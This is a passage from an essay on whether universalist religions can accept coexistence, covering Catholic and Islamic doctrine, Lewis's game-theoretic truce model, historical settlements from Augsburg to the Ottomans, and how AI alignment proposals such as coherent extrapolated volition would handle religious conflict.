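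The farmer's reason for leaving the weeds, that pulling them up might uproot the wheat, is a weak basis for coexistence. Aquinas thought the command applied only when that danger existed, so a ruler who could remove heretics without harming the faithful was free to do it. On that reading, the parable supports coexistence only until a ruler can remove them safely. Williams's argument depends on the other detail, that Christ gave the work to angels. If weeding was never the servants' job, it doesn't become theirs when they get better at it. A drafter who hears a preacher cite this parable should ask which of the two reasons the preacher has in mind.

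### Hope for people who never join

Believers have less reason to rescue their neighbours if God may save them without conversion. The Second Vatican Council taught in *Lumen Gentium* (1964) that people who through no fault of their own do not know the gospel, but sincerely seek God and try to follow their conscience, can attain salvation. This position, which theologians call inclusivism, holds that Christ saves everyone who is saved, including some who have never heard of him. In the eleventh or early twelfth century, the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali extended a similar hope to most of the Christians and Turks of his day. He thought God would excuse people who had never heard of Muhammad or had heard only slanders about him, but not those who had learned the truth about him and turned away.

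Some Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone. Origen taught a version of this in the third century, and the philosopher David Bentley Hart defended it in *That All Shall Be Saved* (2019). He argues that a good God who creates the world freely, knowing how it will end, would not create anyone destined to suffer forever. Opponents cite the verse in Matthew about eternal punishment. If Hart is right, Craig Duncan's official would not save anyone from eternal suffering by persecution, although she might still hope to shorten someone's time in a temporary hell.

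The share of people who hold such hopes varies widely. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, 39 percent of American adults said that someone who does not believe in God can go to heaven, including 68 percent of Catholics but only 21 percent of evangelical Protestants. Earlier Pew surveys found that 56 percent of American Muslims thought many religions could lead to eternal life, compared with a median of 18 percent of Muslims in the other countries surveyed. Living among people of other faiths may have changed American Muslims' views, but they also differ from Muslims elsewhere in education and many other ways. People who say that an unbeliever can go to heaven may also not think it likely. A drafter could use this argument with many Catholics, but it would not persuade most evangelicals.

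### From the Syllabus to religious freedom

The Catholic Church is the best evidence that a universalist religion can come to accept coexistence after rejecting it. In *The Syllabus of Errors* (1864), Pius IX condemned eighty propositions, including the claims that everyone is free to embrace the religion that reason leads him to think true, that the Church has no power to use force, and that Catholic countries had been wise to let immigrants worship publicly in their own way. He also condemned the principle of non-intervention. He had first done so in 1860, when Piedmont was invading the Papal States and other governments were citing the principle as a reason not to help him. He was therefore asking for the kind of protection that a common army would provide.

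He was less severe about salvation than the list suggests. He condemned having "good hope" for *all* who are outside the Church, citing his 1863 letter. In the same letter, he wrote that people who live honestly and cannot help their ignorance of the true religion can attain eternal life. *Lumen Gentium* built on a hope he had already allowed.

The distance is much greater on religious freedom. On 7 December 1965 the bishops approved *Dignitatis Humanae* by 2,308 votes to 70. They declared that everyone has a right to be free from coercion in religion, in public and in private, within the limits of public order. They added that a government does wrong if it stops people from joining or leaving a religious community. A state may still give one religion special recognition, but it must then protect the freedom of all the others. In a passage quoted by Commonweal, the theologian Joseph Ratzinger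 described the Council's texts on religious liberty, world religions and the modern world as "a kind of countersyllabus".

Forty years later, as Pope Benedict XVI, he gave a more careful account in a speech (Vatican, 2005). He said the nineteenth-century popes had been responding to a radical liberalism that left the Church almost no room. Their decisions about that liberalism could change with circumstances, while the principles behind them stayed the same. A Catholic could accept religious freedom because people must live together, or because a person can adopt the truth only by becoming convinced of it, but never on the ground that nobody can know the truth about God. Benedict added that the early martyrs had died for freedom of conscience as well as for their faith.

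A Church might accept religious freedom because people of different faiths need to live together, or because faith requires conviction. Only the second reason gives the drafter of a coexistence plan what she wants, because it applies even on an island where everybody is Catholic. The first could lead a Church to accept freedom only while it has rivals.

### Whether the Church gave up force or stopped using it

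Catholics still disagree about how much the Council changed. The Swiss philosopher Martin Rhonheimer, a priest of Opus Dei, writes in *Benedict XVI’s “Hermeneutic of Reform” and Religious Freedom* (2011) that on religious freedom the Council taught precisely what Pius IX had condemned. Pius thought the state had to protect the true religion by limiting the others, whereas the Council held that the right to religious freedom belonged to persons, not to truth. In Rhonheimer's view this did not contradict any dogma, because the Church has no timeless doctrine of the state. The first Christians had asked the emperors only to let them profess their faith.

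The English philosopher Thomas Pink denies that any doctrine changed. In *Conscience and Coercion* (First Things, 2012), he argues that the Church had never let the state coerce people in religion on the state's own authority. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez defended the view in 1613, and Leo XIII taught it in 1885, that this authority belongs to the Church and that Catholic rulers who punished heretics were acting as its agents. He says the Church stopped authorising rulers to do so in 1965, which made coercion by the state wrong but did not change the Church's own authority to punish heresy and apostasy among people it considers its subjects.

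Those subjects include many people who have never thought of themselves as Catholics. John Lamont explains in *Catholic Teaching on Religion and the State* that, for Suárez, the Church has jurisdiction over everyone with a valid baptism, which includes most Protestants. On this view, the Church's jurisdiction would extend across the borders of a settlement to people on a Lutheran island, and a civil register of membership would directly contradict that claim.

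Pink's best evidence comes from the drafting of the declaration. Some bishops wanted to add that religious liberty is compatible with the Church's use of sanctions on its own members. The drafting commission refused because the text did not deal with freedom inside the Church. The bishops also wrote that the declaration left intact the traditional teaching on the duties of individuals and societies towards the true religion. One of the old church councils they cited against forced baptism had, in the same passage, demanded force to keep the baptised from leaving.

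Against this, the bishops wrote that people must be free from coercion by "any human power", and that faith by its nature excludes all human coercion. Those words seem to rule out a bishop having an apostate fined. Rhonheimer also points out that Pius IX's opponents included devout Catholics who wanted freedom of worship and the press, so Pius was not opposing unbelief alone. Pink answered on the traditionalist blog Rorate Caeli (2011) that earlier general councils had also addressed religious liberty, and had treated the Church's authority to coerce as a matter of faith. The legal philosopher John Finnis has since argued for a wider immunity from coercion than Pink allows. *The never ending story of Dignitatis humanae* (2022) analyses their exchange.

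In most countries the dispute has few consequences, because no government would enforce a bishop's sentence. It would matter a great deal on an island governed by bishops, where the Church would have its own police. On Pink's reading, *Dignitatis Humanae* protects people only from the state, so the clergy could say that they were acting as the Church. A drafter can leave the theology unsettled and ask the community to promise that neither its clergy nor its officials will use physical force, fines or confiscation against anyone for leaving the faith. Rhonheimer could agree to that as a matter of right, while Pink could agree to it as a policy, which could later change.

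### Andrew March's search for Islamic reasons

Islam has no council that could vote on whether to accept coexistence, so anyone looking for Islamic reasons to do so has to search the works of many jurists. The political theorist Andrew March did this in *Islam and Liberal Citizenship* (2009), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, *Islamic doctrines of citizenship in liberal democracies* (2006). He asked whether a devout Muslim could accept citizenship in a non-Muslim liberal democracy on principle. He began with the objections. Islamic tradition had generally taught against submitting to non-Muslim rule or forming bonds of loyalty with non-Muslim societies, as he explains in *Islamic Foundations for a Social Contract in non-Muslim Liberal Democracies* (2007).

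A minority of jurists concluded that Muslims must emigrate from non-Muslim countries, as Muhammad had left Mecca for Medina. According to the Law and Religion Forum (2013), March finds that the dominant view lets them stay as long as they can practise their religion. His argument for loyalty depends on the great weight Islamic law gives to promises, including promises to unbelievers. A Muslim who lives in a country under its guarantee of safety, called *aman*, must obey its laws in return. Rachel Woodlock's review of *Islam and Liberal Citizenship* adds that March also draws on God's decree of religious diversity to support fair dealing with non-Muslims.

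This argument suits a treaty between islands, since a treaty is a promise, but it is harder to apply to the common army. March could find no substantial basis in traditional doctrine for Muslims to fight other Muslims on behalf of a non-Muslim state, even against an invader. He proposes neutrality instead, with a Muslim citizen refusing to help the invaders and promising not to take up arms against her own country. A drafter could likewise let a Muslim community pay for hospitals or coastal defences instead of sending soldiers to fight other Muslims. The other communities might fairly ask for an exemption too.

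March also worried about the motives of some jurists he studied, who allow Muslims to take part in politics only because it benefits Muslims. He accepts this if it leads to a real commitment to the political order, but not if the aim is to Islamise the country gradually. In *Sources of moral obligation to non-muslims in the fiqh al-aqalliyyat*, he finds that several contemporary jurists who write for Muslim minorities want a richer relationship of moral obligation towards their neighbours. But in a talk recorded by the University of Oxford (2025), a speaker said that many Muslim scholars treat cooperation with liberalism as a *modus vivendi*, tolerable but not ideal.

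A Muslim reviewer in the *Journal of Law & Religion* admired the book but thought its method separated doctrine too sharply from the people who hold it. Someone could use March's own sources to accuse Muslim members of the United States Congress of planning to stay neutral in a war with Iran, which would be grossly unfair to politicians who had never said so. The same objection applies to any drafter who works from books. March shows that a Muslim could accept coexistence on principle, but only the Muslims at the negotiating table can say whether they do.

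### Respectful neighbours who prefer to live apart

Ordinary believers may accept coexistence without any theory of it. Pew interviewed about 30,000 adults across India between late 2019 and early 2020 and published the results in 2021. In the survey, 84 percent said that respecting all religions was very important to being truly Indian, and 80 percent said that respecting other religions was very important to their own religious identity. Yet 67 percent of Hindus and 80 percent of Muslims thought it very important to stop women in their community from marrying outside it. More than a third of Hindus would not accept a Muslim as a neighbour. Three quarters of Muslims wanted access to their own religious courts for family disputes, but 30 percent of Hindus supported this.

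Many of these people would probably like a separate-community settlement, and the survey shows that wanting to live apart is compatible with sincere respect. But some of them dislike their neighbours, and respect that depends on distance may not last through a quarrel over a temple. The answers are also weak evidence of how people would respond to missionaries. Nearly everyone Pew interviewed still belonged to the religion of their childhood, so most had never had to decide how much to respect a faith that was converting their children.

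### Why these reasons favour open borders

A religion's principled acceptance of coexistence may not cover the form of coexistence a drafter has in mind, as *Dignitatis Humanae* shows. The bishops argued that people have a duty to seek the truth, and that they do so by explaining to one another what they have found, or think they have found. A person seeking the truth needs both freedom from force and other people to talk to. The bishops therefore said that every religious community has a right to teach and bear witness in public, provided that it avoids coercion and unworthy persuasion, especially of poor or uneducated people. They also repeated that the Church must preach to all nations. Benedict linked this mission to religious freedom when he said that a missionary Church must work for the freedom of the faith.

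A Catholic who is convinced by this argument has a principled reason to accept an open settlement and reject a sealed one. The declaration allows only the limits that public order requires, and a permanent ban on all outside preaching goes well beyond that. An island whose adults had all chosen seclusion might claim an exception, since the Church has blessed enclosed monasteries for centuries. But the island, unlike a monastery, would raise children who had not chosen seclusion.

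The Islamic argument has a similar limit. Woodlock reports that March finds the case for living in a non-Muslim state stronger where Muslims are free to manifest their religion, including by proselytising openly. Muslims with their own island would not need permission to live among non-Muslims, so a sealed border would raise a question about whether the treaty is valid, not whether their residence is lawful. In a well-known saying, Muhammad tells Muslims to keep the conditions they agree to, except any that forbid what is lawful or permit what is unlawful. A jurist who thinks Muslims must offer Islam to every people could hold that a promise not to do so is void. Another might reply that, as al-Ghazali thought, God will excuse people whom the message never reached.

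Religions that believe outsiders can be saved may also still want to preach to them. The passage in *Lumen Gentium* about people who never heard the gospel comes just before one on the Church's duty to preach it. In 1890 American Universalists, who believed that God would save everyone, sent missionaries to Japan. Williams comes closest to a believer who could accept a border closed to missionaries. He wrote in 1645 that he could have brought great numbers of Native Americans to baptism and Sunday worship, but had held back because he thought such conversions false and doubted that anyone still had authority to make true ones. Even so, he wanted preachers to be free to speak, and he held back out of conscience, not because a law required it.

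Some groups want to preach to their neighbours while restricting their neighbours' preaching to them. The Society of St Pius X, which rejects much of the Council's teaching, agrees that nobody should force conversions. Rhonheimer quotes a letter to a German newspaper in which one of the Society's priests says the real disagreement is over how far a state may limit the spread of a false faith. Pink likewise describes a traditional authority to use coercion against unbaptised outsiders who proselytise among Catholics. Malaysia's constitution lets governments restrict the preaching of other religions to Muslims, but gives followers of those religions no equivalent protection from Muslim preachers. A drafter should therefore ask each community whether it would admit its neighbours' missionaries on the terms it wants for its own. Catholics who follow Rhonheimer could say yes. If the neighbours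 still insist on keeping missionaries out, those Catholics might sign under public protest.

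## Testing whether a truce would last

A believer who finds no reason in her faith to leave her neighbours alone may still do so because she might lose a war against them. She then accepts coexistence as a truce, or *modus vivendi*, because she thinks the alternatives are worse, and she will reconsider if power shifts. A truce is the best a drafter can hope for with some groups, so the drafter needs to know when those groups would sign one and what would make them break it.

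### What the Inquisitor gains from a treaty

Lewis invented his Inquisitor to test John Stuart Mill's defence of toleration in *On Liberty* (1859). On Lewis's reading, Mill offers believers and unbelievers the same benefits, which neither side disputes: toleration avoids the risk of suppressing a truth by mistake, keeps beliefs from turning into "dead dogma" by letting people challenge them, and helps people get better at choosing through practice. The Inquisitor accepts all of this and still finds suppression better. He wants to protect the people who would otherwise listen to heretics, and does not hope to save the heretics themselves by forcing them to convert.

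Lewis then supposes that the heretics feel the same way about the orthodox. Each side now ranks four outcomes in the same order, from best to worst:

1. It suppresses the other side, which goes on tolerating it.
2. The two sides tolerate each other.
3. They fight, and the winner suppresses the loser.
4. It tolerates the other side, which suppresses it.

Neither side can have its favourite outcome, because the other will fight back. Mutual toleration can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own conduct. If the heretics will tolerate the orthodox for exactly as long as the orthodox tolerate them, an Inquisitor who resumes persecution gets a war, which he likes less than mutual toleration. But war is an equilibrium too. If the heretics are already fighting, an Inquisitor who stops fighting alone gets his worst outcome. So two groups can fight for decades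 although both would prefer peace. Lewis thinks they might escape by negotiating, by one side making a first move, or by gradually reaching an unwritten understanding.

Not every Inquisitor ranks toleration above war. One who expects an easy victory will fight, and Lewis says that no appeal to the general good could then show him he had miscalculated. An Inquisitor facing an equal may accept a truce for several reasons. He may think he would probably lose. He may think that a triumph of heresy would do more harm than a triumph of orthodoxy would do good, perhaps because it would last longer. Or he may expect to win many souls by argument. The heretics may expect the same, since each side believes that truth gives it the advantage. Both can enter the truce with that hope, though one side will be disappointed.

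Each side keeps Lewis's treaty out of fear of what the other would do, rather than out of honour. This works provided that neither side can secretly prepare a surprise attack, so inspectors are more useful than oaths to someone drafting such a treaty.

### The odds at which a group would rather fight

A short calculation shows how good the terms must be. Let p be a group's own estimate of its chance of winning a war. Score victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and ignore the cost of the fighting for now. The expected value of war is

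100 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = 100p

A group that scores a settlement at T prefers it to war when T is greater than 100p, which means

p < T/100

The hypothetical group that seeks universal adherence scored the sealed settlement at 50 and the open one at 60. It will therefore accept the sealed settlement if it thinks its chance of victory is below 50 percent, and the open one if it thinks that chance is below 60 percent. The group might score the compromise, which keeps borders closed but allows each missionary faith one public meeting per generation, at 55.

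Suppose also that the group has large families and that, over thirty years, its estimate of its chances rises from 45 percent to 58 percent.

| Terms | Score | Chance of victory 45% | 52% | 58% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 50 | Keeps the treaty | Fights | Fights |
| Public meeting once a generation | 55 | Keeps the treaty | Keeps the treaty | Fights |
| Open | 60 | Keeps the treaty | Keeps the treaty | Keeps the treaty |

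War is worth 45 points at the start, when any of the three treaties would hold. By the end it is worth 58, and only the open settlement would still hold, by two points. Letting preachers in has a much larger effect on the group that has only a duty to preach, raising its threshold from 60 percent to 90 percent.

The growing group's neighbours might prefer to rewrite a sealed treaty before it breaks. If the insular group is the only opponent and judges the odds the same way, it gives itself a 42 percent chance of winning. It scored the open settlement at 70, so it would rather admit missionaries than fight. This would keep the peace, but it would also teach the growing group that threats work. Once that group's chance of winning passes 60 percent, none of the three treaties will keep it from fighting.

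Groups also misjudge their chances. If two rivals each expect a 58 percent chance of winning, both can't be right, and at least one is heading for a war it should not have wanted. A group may also break a treaty because it expects to decline. Suppose its chance of winning is 48 percent today, just low enough for it to keep a sealed treaty worth 50 points, but it believes its rival will attack in twenty years, when its own chance will have dropped to 30 percent. Apart from the twenty years of peace, the treaty is worth only 30 points to the group, so it has a reason to attack now.

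If a group loses c points by going to war, whether or not it wins, the threshold becomes (T + c)/100. When c is 20, even the group with a 58 percent chance of winning values war at 38 points and would keep the sealed treaty. Most people may weigh war this way. Lewis's Inquisitor, like the official in Duncan's wager, gives the horrors of war almost no weight beside salvation, so for him c is close to zero. A drafter can deter him by making him likely to lose, but hardly at all by making victory more damaging.

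In a footnote, Lewis considers a treaty that bans proselytising as well as persecution. It could stop either creed from dying out slowly and peacefully. But he thinks it would hold only if neither side had much confidence in its powers of persuasion. A faith that expects to win arguments has little reason to sign. Each government would also have to restrain its own zealots.

### How a truce might outlive the balance of power

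The last column of the table resembles an objection that Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, makes to every *modus vivendi*. He compares it to a treaty between two states that keep their word while it suits them but would pursue their aims at each other's expense if conditions changed. His test is whether a group would still support the terms if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants fail this test because both held that a ruler must uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Green (2006), in a set of teaching notes titled *Lewis, Mill, and Milquetoast*, classes Lewis's treaty as a kind of *modus vivendi*.

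Lewis concedes that he has so far described a "grudging truce between enemies". He then replaces his two sides with many factions that grow, shrink, split and change allies. A faction that made separate treaties with each rival strong enough to be worth appeasing, and persecuted everyone else, would keep making mistakes. It might, for instance, attack a weak sect without realising that one of its partners was protecting it. A single loose treaty that covers everybody is easier to keep, even though it also protects weak factions that have nothing to offer in return and intolerant ones that promise nothing. Lewis warns against exceptions, because each one gives the parties something to argue about and a way to disguise a violation. In time, people who always end up complying may stop calculating whether to comply and tolerate one another out of habit.

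A truce doesn't change what the parties think of each other's beliefs. Méndez Pinto (2024), in *Tolerancia lewisiana*, calls this toleration as a practice, in contrast to toleration as a virtue. People can practice toleration without valuing it for itself, as long as they want to be tolerant after weighing all the consequences.

Rawls hopes that living under fair institutions will change believers' doctrines themselves. Most believers, he says, have never worked out exactly how their politics follows from their religion. They can come to appreciate fair institutions first, and if they later notice a conflict with their doctrine, they may revise the doctrine. He suggests that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to believe in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms. Rousseau had instead concluded that people cannot live at peace with those they believe are damned.

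Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy, who sit on juries together and work in the same offices. Separate communities would give people far fewer chances to change their minds in this way, because believers would rarely meet those they consider heretics. Separation makes quarrels rarer, but it may also keep a truce from turning into principled acceptance. An open settlement would bring some believers into regular contact with outsiders, if only as missionaries.

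### The Peace of Augsburg

The closest historical parallel to a separate-community settlement comes from the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of hundreds of mostly German territories. Emperor Charles V defeated an alliance of Lutheran princes in 1547, but five years later other princes rose against him and he had to flee. Neither side could now count on winning. In 1555 the Imperial Diet, the assembly of princes and cities, agreed that rulers could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism and require their subjects to follow that choice or emigrate. Lawyers later summed up this rule as *cuius regio, eius religio* (whose realm, his religion). According to the University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555*, the settlement granted no toleration to individuals.

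*The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, in the German History in Documents and Images version, gave subjects a limited right to emigrate. They could take their families and sell their property once they had paid their tax arrears and bought their release from serfdom. Rulers also promised not to "induce" one another's subjects to convert, or to protect those subjects against their own lords. The University of Oregon translation has "force" instead of "induce", which would allow peaceful preaching. But the German text used one verb for pressing people and another for luring them away, so the settlement was closer to barring outside persuasion than to allowing it, at least between governments. Some cities where both religions already had churches had to keep both.

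The signatories called the peace provisional, to last until Christians reunited, but declared that it would stay in force forever if Christians never reunited. This let each side sign without giving up the hope that everyone would one day share its faith.

Lewis's warning about exceptions fits what happened next. The peace excluded everyone who was neither Catholic nor Lutheran. Calvinism then spread, led by the Palatinate, one of the most important principalities, and Calvinist rulers had no secure place in the treaty. Another clause required a bishop who ruled a territory to resign if he left the Catholic Church. Ferdinand, the emperor's brother, imposed this clause after the two sides failed to agree on it. When the archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant in 1582 and tried to keep his lands, Catholic troops drove him out in a five-year war.

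In 1629, after a run of Catholic victories in the Thirty Years' War, Emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to return all the church property they had taken since 1552. Rawls's test predicts this, although Ferdinand claimed he was interpreting the peace rather than breaking it. A Swedish invasion soon made his order unenforceable.

The model explains the pope's response less well. It predicts that Urban VIII would have welcomed the order, but according to Jaitner, in *The Popes and the Struggle for Power*, he gave it no active support. Rome's stated objection was that the order rested on the Peace of Augsburg, which no pope had recognised, but Jaitner argues that the real reason was Urban's fear of the Habsburgs, the emperor's family, in Italy. Rome even tolerated an alliance between Catholic France and Lutheran Sweden against the Catholic emperor. A model with two religions as the players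 cannot explain a war in which members of the same religion fought each other over territory and dynastic power.

Rome had never accepted the Peace of Augsburg, but for a long time it had avoided saying so. A German cardinal protested in 1555, while Pope Paul IV took no binding position. In 1566 the papal envoy Giovanni Francesco Commendone considered a formal protest but decided against it, partly on the advice of the Jesuit Peter Canisius. Rome continued to refrain from formal protest until 1641. The drafter of a truce may sometimes have to settle for that kind of silence from a religious authority that cannot approve it.

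### The Peace of Westphalia

The treaties that ended the war in 1648 restored the Augsburg system and brought the Calvinists into it. In most of the Empire, each church's legal position now depended on its position in 1624, so a prince who changed his religion could no longer make his subjects follow him. In the Diet, Catholics and Protestants would negotiate religious disputes as two separate blocs, so neither could outvote the other. These rules made it less useful for either side to grow stronger within the treaty, though they did not stop anyone from starting a war. The system lasted until 1803.

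Pope Innocent X declared the religious terms void. He backdated his brief, *Zelo domus Dei*, to November 1648; Jaitner says he sent it out in August 1650, while Régibeau, in *Beyond protest*, puts its publication in 1651. The brief had little effect, because the negotiators had expected such a protest and added clauses to the treaties under which no protest could invalidate them.

While the Church protested that the terms were unlawful, its diplomats could still welcome an end to the killing. Régibeau found that other papal diplomats' letters were much more favorable to the peace than the protest was. The envoy in Madrid hoped it would lead to general calm in Christendom. In June 1648 the envoy in Brussels sent Rome an admiring report on the fireworks celebrating a separate treaty between Spain and the Protestant Dutch. At about the same time, his uncle, the chief papal mediator in Münster,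 was protesting against that treaty.

The treaties of 1648 held because the Catholic princes who commanded the armies accepted them. A protest from bishops who govern their own island should worry a drafter more than the pope's protest worried the signatories.

It is also doubtful that the princes made anything like the Inquisitor's calculation. The war had killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands, possibly more. Lewis wonders whether the old treaties between Catholic and Protestant powers were stable bargains over what mattered most to each side, or only an escape from the horrors of war. If they were an escape, the peace depended mainly on the term c, which shrinks as the people who remember the war die. That makes it harder to explain why the peace lasted for 155 years, though habit and the new rules in the Diet are probably a large part of the answer.

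### The Edict of Nantes

In France, Protestants received their rights from a king who could take them back. Henry IV, a Protestant who had become a Catholic to secure the throne, issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598 after more than thirty years of civil war. It gave the Huguenots, the French Calvinists, freedom of conscience, public worship in certain places and access to public office. A supplementary grant let them keep garrisons in dozens of fortified towns for eight years, and the crown later extended the term. Pope Clement VIII, who had absolved Henry in 1595, did not revoke the absolution, but he complained that liberty of conscience for everyone was the worst thing in the world. The French Catholic clergy pressed for restrictions on the Huguenots for most of the following century.

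The fortified towns gave the Huguenots a real chance of winning a war. In 1628 Louis XIII starved the most important of them, La Rochelle, into surrender, and the next year he took away the Huguenots' remaining military privileges but left them their freedom of worship. His son Louis XIV revoked the edict in October 1685, although Henry had called it "perpetual and irrevocable". Louis's order closed the Protestant churches and forbade ordinary believers to leave the country, but some 200,000 left anyway. Pope Innocent XI congratulated Louis, despite their long quarrel over control of the French Church.

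The model explains why the edict was in danger once the Huguenots had lost their strongholds, but not why the crown waited another 56 years to revoke it. France was at war with Spain for much of that time, the Huguenots had been loyal during a rebellion around 1650, and ministers valued their trade and taxes. When Louis revoked the edict, he claimed that it was no longer needed because most Huguenots had already converted. They could not have won a war, so for a generation or more their safety had depended on the crown having other priorities, and a treaty could not guarantee that those priorities would last.

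### The Ottoman communities

The Ottoman sultans ruled over millions of Christians and Jews and could have persecuted them much more harshly than they did. Soon after Mehmed II conquered Constantinople in 1453, he installed a new Orthodox patriarch, and over time the Orthodox, the Armenians and the Jews ran their own worship, schools and courts for family matters. Historians doubt that this was a single formal system before the nineteenth century. Non-Muslims paid a special tax and, with few exceptions, could not hold high office unless they converted. Muslims were forbidden to leave Islam, and the state executed apostates until the sultan promised Britain in 1844 that it would stop. For several centuries officials also took boys from Christian villages, converted them and trained them as soldiers and administrators.

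The threshold calculation implies that a ruler who is nearly certain to win should suppress rival religions. The Ottoman sultans had practical reasons not to, since their Christian subjects paid taxes and might have rebelled or sought help from foreign kings. Islamic law also required them to protect Christians and Jews who accepted Muslim rule, and religious scholars taught the same. Rulers and religious authorities therefore agreed on coexistence, as they never did over Westphalia. This coexistence largely passes Rawls's test, because it rested on the dominant group's own beliefs and lasted for centuries while that group was dominant. But no community in an equal settlement would accept its terms, and the levy of Christian boys violated even the protection that Islamic law seemed to promise.

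Some Christian leaders approved for their own reasons. A pamphlet printed in Constantinople in 1798, under the name of the patriarch of Jerusalem, told Orthodox Christians that God had raised up the Ottoman Empire to protect them from the heresies of the Latin West. The patriarchs had an interest in saying so, since the sultan upheld their authority over other Christians.

In the nineteenth century, Greeks, Serbs and Bulgarians fought for states of their own, and Ottoman rulers came to see the empire's remaining Christians as a threat to its survival. In 1915 the government began deporting and massacring the Armenians, and killed perhaps a million people or more. The men who ordered this were nationalists with little interest in converting anyone to Islam or enforcing Islamic law. Someone drafting a truce who had assessed only what the followers of each religion wanted from the others would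 not have foreseen this danger.

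## Judging settlements that an advanced AI would design or enforce

The truces between Catholics and Protestants lasted only while the rulers who had armies chose to keep them. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a different enforcer, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. They think it could guard every border and that no army could defeat it. In Alexander's account, a wizard sets up UniGov, but these writers think engineers might one day build something like it.

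Engineers would have to decide what rules to give an advanced AI that designs or enforces a settlement, and separate communities are a popular answer. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) reviews writing from several overlapping research communities concerned with AI and the long-term future, and concludes that Nozick's framework is arguably the closest they have to a shared picture of a good world after advanced AI.

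### What people would want if they knew more

An older proposal tries to avoid choosing a social order in advance. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligence should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those improved wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

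Agreement here depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. He wanted opponents to be able to block a plan more easily than supporters could push it through, and he wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Under these rules, no religion could get the AI to convert the world over the objections of a determined minority. But Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules within two days, because he worried that if the AI started out with a rule requiring compromise, people might never be able to agree to remove it.

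Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains what the AI should do when people's wishes conflict. Nearly everyone would want it to stop a hostile machine from killing them, but they would not agree on pizza toppings, so it should leave pizza toppings alone. If religion is like pizza toppings, the AI would leave each community to its own faith. A drafter would still have to decide who may preach to whom. An AI that stays out of religion lets a missionary keep preaching and also lets villagers lock her out, so the result depends on what each side can already enforce.

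In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter expected people's improved wishes to include strong support for non-interference. Another objected that a large share of the world's population rejects non-interference. The objector said that believers in most Christian denominations and in mainstream Islam want to enforce conversion, because God commands it or because it saves people from hell. The objector also found it suspicious to expect that other people would adopt one's own values if they knew more. The first commenter doubted that radical Islamists' views would survive reflection, but admitted being frightened that some might. Both then said they would feel safer if the AI consulted only a small, trusted team. A believer could reasonably take this as a warning that the designers will count her wishes only as long as they expect to like them.

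The claim about enforced conversion is exaggerated. The Catholic bishops rejected religious coercion in 1965, and even Qutb did not want to force anyone to become a Muslim. Pew's 2013 survey found that many Muslims believe they have a duty to try to convert others, but this doesn't mean they want to use force. The narrower objection that many believers want their religious law to apply to everyone holds up better. In the same survey, 74 percent of Egyptian Muslims who wanted Islamic law to be the law of the land also wanted it to apply to non-Muslims, although at least half of this group said so in only five of the 21 countries where Pew asked. Many believers may therefore reject non-interference, but more because of what they think the law should be than because they want to force anyone to convert.

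Some universalists might welcome Yudkowsky's proposal because they expect its outcome to favour their religion. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear that they have misunderstood Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist who was building a superintelligence, and realise that he would never agree to consult only Muslims. So they tell him to consult everyone, and to extrapolate far enough for all of humanity to see "the light of Islam". Arbital compares such an agreement to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but accept the same experiment, and adds that people can agree more easily before they know the answer.

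This resembles a truce in which each side expects to win the argument, except that the AI would announce a result. Yudkowsky considered letting one person, a "Last Judge", look at the result and, if it was terrible, stop the AI. He also wrote that he would not want his imaginary terrorists to discover that everyone would end up an atheist, because they might be tempted to interfere. A Christian who thinks that faith is a gift from God has a reason to refuse at the outset. She may doubt that learning more facts would bring anyone to believe, and if so, a prediction that people would remain unbelievers is no evidence to her about whether they are right.

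### How a wish to hurt people gives a minority power

Arbital suggests handling disagreements with an imaginary parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. They must bargain as if a lottery settled the vote, so that an option with 1 percent of the votes had a 1 percent chance of winning. The lottery never takes place, but pretending that it will gives minorities bargaining power, and without that power 51 percent of people could do whatever they liked to the other 49 percent.

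Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this arrangement gives extraordinary power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose there are 100 delegates, and 99 of them want a peaceful settlement. They score peace at 1 and getting nothing at all at 0. The last delegate has another plan, which the others score at H. If nobody makes a deal, the 99 value the lottery at

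0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × H

The table shows how much they would give up to avoid it.

| What the last delegate wants | Score the 99 give it (H) | Value of the lottery to them | Most they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missionaries may preach everywhere | 0.8 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Everyone must live under one religion | −2 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Everyone else goes to a man-made hell | −100 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
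| Everyone else goes to a much worse hell | −1,000 | −9.01 | 10.01 |

The score of −100 comes from a note Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023, agreeing with Cederborg. If 1 percent of people want to put everyone else in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth slightly less than nothing to the majority, who would do better to hand over the entire future than to accept the lottery. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not competent to build such an AI.

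With the worse hell, the majority would even accept a guaranteed punishment that they score at −5, since that is better than −9.01. The last delegate will agree if he prefers a guaranteed lesser punishment to a 1 percent chance of the full one. All 100 then vote for a punishment that 99 of them dread. In Cederborg's version, the last delegate represents a few fanatics who think heretics deserve to suffer. They aren't bluffing, so a rule against threats would not stop them. A more intelligent AI makes this worse, because the majority will accept almost any torment if the AI can devise a far more terrible one.

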